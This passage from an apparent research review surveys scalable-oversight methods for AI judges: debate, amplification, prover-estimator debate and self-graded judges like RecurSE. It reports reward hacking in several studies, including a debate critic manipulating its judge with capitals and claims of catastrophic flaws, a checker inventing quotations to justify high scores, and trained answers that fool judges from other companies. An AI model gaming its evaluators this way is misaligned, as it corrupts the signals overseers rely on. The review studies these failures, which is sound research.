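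That assumption is the hardest to grant for AI judges. Models that all overrate polished writing make the same mistakes on the same cases, and thirty of them may provide little more information than one. Now suppose the biased panel's average verdict in each group, 0.9 or 0.3, serves as the final report. Starting from a forecast of 0.5, a quick judge that reports 0.6 earns 0.020 on average, while a judge that knows the true rate and reports 0.4 loses 0.061.

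The market has other equilibria besides honest reporting. In one, everyone ignores their information and repeats the previous forecast. They all earn zero because nobody improves on that forecast, and nobody gains by deviating. This outcome is unattractive because honest forecasters expect to earn more. In another equilibrium, everyone swaps "yes" and "no". If the market starts at 0.5, the swapped reports earn exactly as much as honest ones, because payments depend only on how the reports compare with each other. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these equilibria less plausible, and forecasters who already know what the question means would indeed have to coordinate on the swap.

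The paper contains no experiments but calls for them. A review of the field, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), objects to the name because the design is closer to peer prediction (paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's) than to a traditional market. The review also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The review does not count this as evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments. It argues that if everyone knew a market would settle at its own final price, the market would be a bubble with no fundamental value.

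Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a variant for designers who have k forecasters they already trust. The trusted forecasters go last, and honesty spreads backward from them through the chain. For AI judges, the final places would have to go to people or models whose accuracy someone had tested against known answers, on questions similar enough for the results to apply.

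## Questions answered by way of smaller questions

Some questions are too large for a judge to settle by reading carefully. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Collecting data on the long-term results would take about ten years, but a person can split the question into smaller ones about usefulness, cost and risk, and keep splitting until each is easy. The verdict on the whole must then be consistent with the verdicts on its parts. This constraint applies between each question in the tree and its parts, so it requires neither a sequence of moves nor a later judge with more evidence.

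### Amplification as a fixed-point equation

Iterated amplification, a method from Christiano and colleagues, trains a question-answering model X with the help of a human H. H reads a question and asks a subquestion whose answer would help, and a copy of the current X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question, and X trains to predict that answer. At first X answers randomly, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and so on.

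If X ever predicts this team perfectly, then for every question Q

X(Q) = H(Q, X(Q₁), …, X(Qₖ))

where Q₁ to Qₖ are the subquestions that H asks. X answers as H would with X to consult. Like the Bellman equation, this has the unknown function on both sides, and the answers on the right are to different questions. In one of the paper's test tasks, the resemblance is exact. The task is to find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links, and the rule is that the distance from x to y is 1 plus the distance to y from the next point on the shortest path. That is a Bellman equation with a cost of 1 per step and no discount.

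Without a discount, the equation has a single solution only if the splitting always ends. In another task, a fixed shuffle σ rearranges 64 items, and the question is where an item ends up after k shuffles. H uses the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), so a question about 32 shuffles becomes two about 16, then questions about 8, 4, 2 and 1. A question about one shuffle is a "primitive question", which gets the correct answer immediately, and these answers determine all the others. If H instead reworded a question and then turned the rewording back into the original, any answer given to both versions would satisfy the equation, as with the two states that led only to each other.

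Training starts with easy questions and moves to harder ones. Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a model first imitates a person doing small tasks. A second model then imitates a person who can consult the first, which is equivalent to imitating a tree of depth two, and each further round adds a level. Similarly, each update in the three-state example made one more state's value exact.

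Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks of this kind. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. X needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with depth, because a right answer at one level needs several right answers from the level below. Suppose X were right 99% of the time at one level, and each answer at a higher level needed two right answers from the level below. If nothing else went wrong, accuracy four levels up would be 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Continued training helps by making the lowest answers almost perfect.

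All five tasks have exact rules for splitting questions into smaller ones, and a hand-written algorithm was used in place of H. The paper acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world questions well.

### What stands in for the result of a game

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 essay by Paul Christiano, compares the method with DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves and predicts the winner. A search of 1,600 steps uses both to choose a better move than the network would alone, and the network then learns to predict the search's choice. Like X, the network learns by imitating a slower, stronger version of itself. The essay describes AlphaGo Zero as converging towards a fixed point of its search procedure.

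However, AlphaGo Zero also learns from who wins, as Charlie Steiner pointed out in a comment on the essay. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general. Another reader suggested that amplification is grounded too, because H must eventually answer without help. Steiner replied that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, a signal X doesn't have.

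Apart from the primitive questions, amplification is constrained only by how H splits questions, answers the smallest ones and combines the results. For the shuffles, those steps follow from mathematics. For the transit system, H has to decide how much an hour of delay matters compared with a million in construction costs. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and describe the objective as implicit in how the human coordinates the copies. But if H undervalues reliability every time, the fixed point will have the same bias, and comparing X with the team will never reveal it.

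Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general objection in a discussion published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He rejected the assumption that "any system composed of aligned subagents is aligned", because agents that each carry out a small piece of an optimisation method may not understand its overall purpose. If he is right, the whole system could be misaligned even if each of H's steps passes its own check.

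### Debate, computed backward from the verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses two competing models instead of a team. The models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the models train by playing against each other.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one call to a library. When the first cites the library's documentation, the second replies that a different version is installed. The human then only has to check which version is installed.

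Every possible debate is a path through a game tree. Let V(s) be the probability that the human will rule for the first debater if both debaters play optimally from position s. Then V(s) is the highest value among the next positions when the first debater speaks next, and the lowest when the second does. At the end of a debate, V(s) is the probability that the human rules for the first debater. The same equation applies to chess, with the game's result in place of the human's verdict.

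Suppose the second debater can raise one of two objections to a plan, and the first has two possible replies to each.

| Objection | Chance that the human favours the plan after reply 1 | After reply 2 | Value under best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Safety | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The second debater raises safety, the first gives reply 1, and the plan is worth 0.7. The human hears only that exchange. In a debate of ten statements with ten options for each, the human would hear one of ten billion possible debates.

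Taking the highest or lowest value never enlarges the largest error, so if every verdict is within 0.05 of the truth, the value at the start is too. But the debaters will seek out verdicts that are wrong in their favour. If clever phrasing raised the verdict on the second safety reply from 0.2 to 0.95, the first debater would use it. The other debater would then prefer the cost objection, and the plan's value would be 0.9 instead of 0.7.

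Irving and colleagues showed that, if the debaters play optimally, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with limited memory but may take an enormous number of steps. That result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the weak branch.

### How errors grow in a tree of claims

A judge who has to estimate the parts and combine them can do much worse. Suppose a claim holds only if three independent subclaims all hold, and each subclaim depends on three more in the same way. The right probability for each of the nine lowest claims is 0.90, but the judge gives 0.95. The table shows the error at each level. For comparison, it includes an otherwise identical tree in which any two of the three parts are enough, and a chain of updates with a discount of 0.9.

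| Level | Estimate when all three must hold | Correct value | Error | Error when two of three are enough | Error with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.857 | 0.729 | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Top | 0.630 | 0.387 | 0.243 | 0.002 | 0.041 |

When all three must hold, two levels multiply the error by almost five, even though every estimate is exactly the product of the three below it and so passes a consistency check. With one more level, the estimate would be 0.25 and the correct value 0.06. The absolute error would be smaller because both numbers are approaching zero, but the estimate would be more than four times the correct value.

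In a tree of claims, unlike in a discounted chain, how much errors grow or shrink depends on how the conclusion follows from its parts. When every step of an argument is essential, the error in the conclusion is nearly the sum of the errors in the steps. Overlapping evidence can keep errors from reaching the conclusion. The errors shrank in the two-of-three tree partly because the three claims were independent. If they always failed together, the error would stay at 0.05.

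### An argument with one flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate in which people acted as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Barnes and Christiano report that new rules dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning halfway through. They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

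For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some size and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably learn to recognise this particular trick.

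Their construction in formal logic is more general. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then splits each claim the same way with a new statement, and exactly one of the four resulting claims is false. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 claims are true.

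The honest debater knows that F is false, but can say only that each of the 1,024 claims has about a 0.1% chance of being the flaw. A judge who accepts all the claims is off by 0.001 on each and by 1 on the conclusion. The error doubles at every level, which is faster than in the table, where independence slowed its growth.

A judge who refused to believe long arguments would also reject honest ones. In two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly worked out, the largest disagreement at the lowest level was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

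*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why debaters can't always write out their whole arguments for a model to check line by line. A version that humans can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a problem, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They expect the same difficulty in amplification, where H may ask subquestions that X cannot answer, and H can't always distinguish the resulting tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it.

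### Paying a debater to find inconsistencies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the claim a probability.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
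3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these imply for the original claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. On average, the prover wins the difference if it named the right direction, and loses it if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues from there. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's next probability.

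The difference in step 4 resembles a temporal-difference error, but here an opponent who can predict its sign can profit from it.

In the argument with 1,024 claims, the estimator can give F a probability of 0 and each half of the argument 0.5, when exactly one of the two halves is false. It then gives each part of the chosen half 0.75, and so on until it reaches 0.999. These probabilities are consistent with each other and correct on average. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so it can't identify which probabilities are too high, and its expected winnings from the comparisons are zero.

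Both parts of the main theorem use a number ρ that describes an argument's stability. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. For a true claim that needs three true subclaims, ρ is 3. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. Unless the subanswers are irrelevant, ρ can't be below 1, because the errors might all occur together. Stability therefore limits how fast errors grow, but it doesn't make them shrink as a discount does.

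For an argument with d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees the following.

- An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, provided that its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim in it. This holds on all but a small share of questions.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average winnings to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a margin that can be as small as one likes. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a bounded factor. This part doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by using an unstable argument.

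Together, these make correct answers the prover's best strategy when a suitable argument exists. The first guarantee works because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose a true claim rests on three subclaims, each of those rests on three more, and a dishonest estimator gives the top claim 0.4 instead of 1. It can stay consistent by giving each subclaim 0.8 and each claim below that 0.933, as long as it treats the possible failures as mutually exclusive. The error shrinks from 0.6 to 0.067 by the time a human sees one of the lowest claims, but the stake grows from 1/27 to 1. The prover therefore loses 0.022 on the opening estimate and gains 0.067 at the end.

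Even with these guarantees, training might need a great many debates to detect the difference between honest and dishonest provers. With ten levels, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/2,048 for ρ = 2 and about one in four million for ρ = 4. The bound on the estimator's size also includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The estimator may be smaller than this upper bound, but the bound grows quickly with the number of subclaims, and stability often comes from having many overlapping pieces of evidence.

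Honest arguments that depend on every step, such as long mathematical proofs, can lose under this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this erring on the side of safety, and suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts. They also assume the human judgments at the bottom are correct, so the theorem does not protect against systematic human mistakes.

An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main proof. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the definition above. Its proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing one by the proof's method would require already knowing the true answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training can find such an estimator.

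### Experiments with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover hardly changed during training. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims strayed from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had the passage.

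Guan and Hou call these failures structural and not a matter of scale, but their experiments are too limited to establish that. The debates were shallow, and training the largest model for just 120 rounds took four days. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on labels from the commercial models instead of penalizing it for inconsistencies between rounds. The results are therefore little evidence of whether that penalty works, but they do show that producing a coherent set of subclaims is hard in itself for small models.

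Simpler debates, without explicit trees of probabilities, have gone better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success in training debaters to significantly improve judges' accuracy. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which only one model argues its case, on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better when the judge was above a certain level of ability, including when Claude Opus 4.6 debated before the weaker Opus 4.5.

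*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* avoids training by sampling several responses and keeping the one that does best in the debate. Choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20–40%. Where selection had begun to favour responses that exploited the judge's mistakes, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem. However, optimising both debaters gave no clear advantage over optimising only the proposer against a fixed critic. The game-tree argument relies on both sides playing well, so one might have expected a stronger critic to help.

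Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate in full training runs on competition mathematics, where they could check the answers. In their set-up, one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a language-model judge reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is right. When the judge scored solutions without a critic, its scores kept rising while the solutions' true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from judge-only training and the best from training on the correct answers.

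The critic also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capitals and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that did not limit the length of the critic's visible output. The researchers obtained their results with such a limit, which they acknowledge might also prevent some substantive criticism.

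## Judges trained on another judge's scores

In debates and trees of subquestions, every probability concerns the original question or some part of it. A checker that grades a judge's work instead estimates how well the judge did. Several groups have trained judges on such grades. Some of those judges clearly improved, but in other cases the reward rose while accuracy stayed the same.

### How RecurSE trains a judge on its own grades

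In *RecurSE*, the judge's only reward is a grade from a copy of itself. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The judge writes eight separate evaluations of one response against a list of criteria, each with its reasoning and a yes or no on every criterion.
2. The copy reads each evaluation, along with everything the judge read, and scores it from 0 to 4. A 0 means that every decision was wrong and the explanation very poor, and a 4 means that every decision was right and the analysis clear.
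3. Training makes the evaluations that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.
4. The copy takes on the judge's new weights.

The researchers discard any evaluation that imitates the checker's prompt, because a judge could otherwise give itself a score of 4 in the text the checker reads.

No equation links the checker's score to the judge's verdicts. A yes can be right or wrong, so any set of verdicts could earn any score from 0 to 4. The score is an objective for the judge to maximise, not a constraint on its verdicts.

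A constraint would be possible if the judge also gave probabilities. A judge that is 70% confident in each of its decisions should expect about 70% of them to be right, so a checker that scored only correctness should give those decisions an average of about 2.8 out of 4. *RecurSE* collects only yes or no, so the checker's scores can't be compared with the judge's confidence. Even with probabilities, a judge and checker with the same weights could easily both be overconfident.

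Training compares each score with the average of the eight, so a checker that raises them all by the same amount has no effect until scores reach the maximum. If all eight evaluations get the same score, the judge learns nothing from that prompt, even if all its decisions were wrong. A judge whose evaluations tie on every prompt is therefore a fixed point of the training, whether or not it is accurate.

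### A higher reward with the same accuracy

The researchers also tried a simpler checker, which gave a yes or no answer on whether the judge had decided each criterion correctly. The reward was the share of yes answers. The table shows how each version changed between steps 10 and 100.

| Checker's output | Reward (0 to 1) | Judge's accuracy | Judge's share of yes verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on each criterion | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.730 → 0.791 |
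| One score from 0 to 4 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 | 0.707 → 0.695 |

With the yes-or-no checker, the reward rose by half but accuracy did not change. The judge and checker shared the same weights and answer format, so training that made the judge more likely to write "yes" did the same to the checker, and each extra "yes" from the checker raised the reward. Changing the checker's output to a number weakened this effect, but the researchers don't claim that it removed every way to raise the reward without improving accuracy.

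The version that failed had the larger rise in reward, so anyone judging by reward alone would have preferred it. The accuracy figures are noticeably higher than those of the main run on the same test set at similar stages. The reason is unclear, so they are best used only to compare the two formats.

### A stopping rule that needs human labels

In the main run, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, for 200 steps with the numerical checker. They selected step 130 using their stopping rule.

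| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Judge's accuracy on all criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Judge's accuracy on HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Checker's average error, in points out of 4 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |

A 12.9-point gain on the hard criteria, from a reward that used no correct answers, is substantial. Two other models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and Qwen3.6-27B, gained less, at 5.2 and 3.9 points.

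After step 130, accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising, but the error rate on the full set more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.3%. A panel of language models labeled the full set, so some of that increase could be disagreement between models. However, accuracy also fell on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations labeled by physicians.

The checker got worse over the same period. It gave 3s and 4s to mediocre evaluations, which moved training towards ties, from which the judge learns nothing, and it occasionally invented quotations to justify a high score. The same procedure reduced the checker's error for 130 steps and then increased it, whereas a contraction would have reduced the error at every step.

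The stopping rule combines the judge's accuracy on the hard criteria, A, with the checker's average error as a fraction of the 4-point scale, e:

V = [ A + 2(1 − e) ] / 3

At step 130, A is 0.737 and e is about 0.26, so V is about 0.74. By step 200, V has fallen to about 0.70, despite the higher accuracy. The checker's error counts double because training depends on differences between scores, and the errors in two scores can add up. If one evaluation is scored one point too high and another one point too low, the difference between their scores is off by two points.

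Calculating either quantity requires the correct verdicts. If the judge decides three of four criteria correctly, for example, the checker should give it a 3, but someone has to know which three were correct. The researchers used 100 prompts with about 250 criteria, and language models proposed labels that people then verified. These labels anchor the judge to correct verdicts, but the researchers used them only to choose one of the 20 versions of the judge saved during training, not to correct individual evaluations.

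The selection method mattered for Qwen3.5-9B. The version with the highest accuracy on the hard criteria, step 180, scored on average 5.4 points below the best version on each of four other benchmarks. The version chosen by the stopping rule scored 1.2 points below. On Gemma, both methods chose the same step. The 95% confidence interval for V at step 130 ran from 0.685 to 0.797, so 100 prompts identify a good range of training steps more reliably than an exact step.

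The improved judge also helped train the next model in the chain. Training Qwen3.6-27B on this judge's choices between pairs of responses raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 80.9% to 81.5%. Training it on the untrained judge's choices lowered the score to 79.0%.

### Replacing the synchronised copy

The researchers also trained the same judge on rewards from other sources. Each pair of figures gives the results for the version they selected and for the version at the end of training. RubricBench tests which of two responses a judge prefers. The last row gives the correlation with human ratings of summaries.

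| Test | No training | Synchronised copy | Copy frozen at the start | External 27B model | Agreement with its own majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | 60.8 | 73.7, 75.9 | 62.7, 61.3 | 73.1, 72.4 | 65.3, 56.5 |
| HealthBench | 82.5 | 85.9, 82.9 | 85.0, 76.0 | 79.8, 79.7 | 82.5, 83.5 |
| RubricBench | 76.0 | 79.1, 77.8 | 76.5, 77.8 | 79.9, 79.4 | 73.1, 73.0 |
| Summaries | 0.422 | 0.441, 0.345 | 0.442, 0.454 | 0.471, 0.459 | 0.447, 0.435 |

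The researchers conclude that the judge and checker need to improve together. The frozen copy barely helped on the hard criteria, which supports this. But the larger external checker, which also never changed, came within a point of the synchronised copy there and did better on RubricBench and the summaries. It also held up much better at the end of training. Its weakness was HealthBench, where the judge ended up worse than before training. Given these results, a developer worried about a judge and checker having identical flaws has good reason to consider an external checker.

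Rewarding the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own verdicts lowered its accuracy on the hard criteria by 4.3 points. The judge could meet its objective without learning anything about the cases, as could the forecasters adjusted to be consistent.

An earlier version of the loop appears in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Llama-3-8B-Instruct played three roles, answering prompts, scoring its answers out of 5, and comparing pairs of its own judgments to decide which was more accurate. Those comparisons trained it as a judge, and the scores trained it to answer. (*RecurSE* lists this method as using an external frozen judge, which is incorrect.)

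After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the comparisons of judgments it reached 35.5%, so those comparisons contributed about 4 of the 16.5 points. The benchmark's grader is a version of GPT-4, so these win rates are based on another model's judgments.

People had a part in this loop too, since the researchers trained the model on human-ranked responses before the first round. They trained it as a judge in only the first two of the four rounds. The model favoured long answers when judging and showed the same bias towards length when judging judgments, so the researchers had to filter out long judgments.

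### Checking whether the faults in a proof are real

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained both levels on human labels, at least at first. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs by the same criteria, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs.

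This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could earn it by giving a flawed proof the correct 0 and citing a fault that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate a sample of the verifier's analyses. They used those ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's. The table shows the result for a proof that the mathematicians scored 0.

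| Verifier's analysis | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 and lists a real fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 and lists only an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores it 1 and lists no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which tell it to check only the faults that the verifier claims to have found. If the verifier reports none, the meta-verifier should accept the analysis "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The meta-verifier therefore protects against false alarms, and only the mathematicians' score penalises a missed error.

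With the second reward, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. The verifier had just been trained to maximise the meta-verifier's ratings, so the rise may not reflect better analyses. The shared-format checker in *RecurSE* produced a similar rise without any real improvement. The evidence of improvement is stronger here because the meta-verifier had learned from experts' ratings of real analyses, but experts would need to rate the new analyses to settle whether they are better.

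Shao and colleagues trained a proof generator on the verifier's scores and also had it assess its own proofs. The reward gives the proof a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. A generator that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

As the proofs became harder to grade, the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. The team sends the remaining proofs to human experts or discards them. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with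 experts' judgments but give no figures.

Once the mathematicians' score is gone, an error that one of the verifier's attempts misses can be caught only by another attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of finding the error, 64 attempts would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognise that kind of error, all 64 will miss it, and the flawed proof will enter the training data labelled as perfect.

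As an outside check, mathematicians graded the final model's best competition proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, they gave it 118 points out of 120. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. These results are good evidence that two rounds without human labels did not seriously corrupt the verifier on competition problems. They are weaker evidence about how it would do on research mathematics or after many more rounds.

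### Wrong answers that several judges accept

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) directly measured how readily one model's blind spot appears in other models. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. To leave room for error, Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, so only about a fifth of its answers were right.

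After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same training method, the judge's scores did not inflate, so the cause was the judge's reward. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

where a is accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m is the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because only wrong answers can inflate the pass rate. A model that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10 points, so the danger is greatest on problems that the model usually gets wrong. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was about 9 points.

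Zhou then showed the answers to judges that were not used in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after training, in one of three runs.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4B Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

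The model had trained only against its own verdicts, but its new mistakes also convinced models from other companies. Training it directly against the unanimous panel made matters worse, and the panel then accepted 73% of its wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to all these judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If so, any voting rule in which more approvals can only help will favour the answers that look most plausible, whether or not they are right.

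When told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the given one, even though the given answer was visible throughout.

This method relies on the consistency constraint that two correct solutions must agree if a problem has only one answer. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. With this verdict as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers from three training runs. The new reward prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy barely improved.

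Having a judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem and has an answer it can match exactly. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 candidate programs. Committing first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but increased the gap from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In a repetition with Gemma, inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

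A *RecurSE* checker reads the judge's reasoning and verdicts before it gives a score, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Zhou's tests. It could instead decide each criterion before reading them, since yes-or-no answers are easy to match. But two independent judges would often agree on a yes or no by chance, so the protection would be weaker than for a numerical answer.

### Critiques of critiques

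*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested chains in which every level answers the original question. The first critic reads two answers before giving their own. The second also reads two critiques of those answers, and the third also reads two critiques of the critiques. Because every level answers the same question and sees everything below it, these chains resemble the quick and careful judges of a proof more than they resemble *RecurSE*.

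In the first experiment, 32 graduates judged each other's work on multiple-choice questions, 64 for each task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote of three critics who read the same two answers. This vote takes about as much total effort as one critique of critiques.

| Task | First answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level more | Vote of three critics |
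|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | | 77.1 |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, but a person higher in the chain also has more material to work from. The critique of critiques scored 4 points higher than the vote of three critics in mathematics and between 0 and 2.6 points higher elsewhere. With 64 questions, each question is worth 1.6 points, so these differences are too small to show that adding a level improves accuracy more than adding votes. The third level did somewhat better, scoring 3.9 and 2.6 points above the best vote of equal effort.

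In the second experiment, the same people judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models on questions that were too hard for most of them. Each cell gives the human's accuracy first, then the model's accuracy at the same level.

| Task and model | First answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8, 46.1 | 53.1, 47.7 | 56.3, 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8, 63.3 | 68.8, 61.7 | 70.3, 64.1 | 65.6 |
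| English, 7B | 34.4, 52.3 | 59.4, 61.7 | 67.2, 64.8 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4, 65.6 | 67.2, 65.6 | 64.1, 68.0 | 71.9 |

People who got 34% of the English questions right on their own got 67% right after reading two answers from the 72B model. But the model's answers were already 66% correct, so most of that gain probably came from following the model. Wen and colleagues say that people consistently did better than the model's previous level. They did in ten of twelve cases, usually by 4 to 9 points.

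The third level lowered human accuracy in three of the four settings, by the equivalent of one to three questions, and raised it in the fourth by the equivalent of five. These results give little support to the idea that each further level makes judging easier. Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. The questions it always answered wrongly would be the hardest test for a chain of critiques, because every answer a critic could read would be wrong.

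When AI models did all the judging, most failed to beat their own first answers at any level of critique. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on a 7B critic's final verdicts. Letting the model under review critique itself first generally helped when that model was larger than the critic. A critic stronger than the model under review did better by judging the answers directly, possibly because the weaker model's critiques misled it.

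## Judges compared only with themselves or with each other

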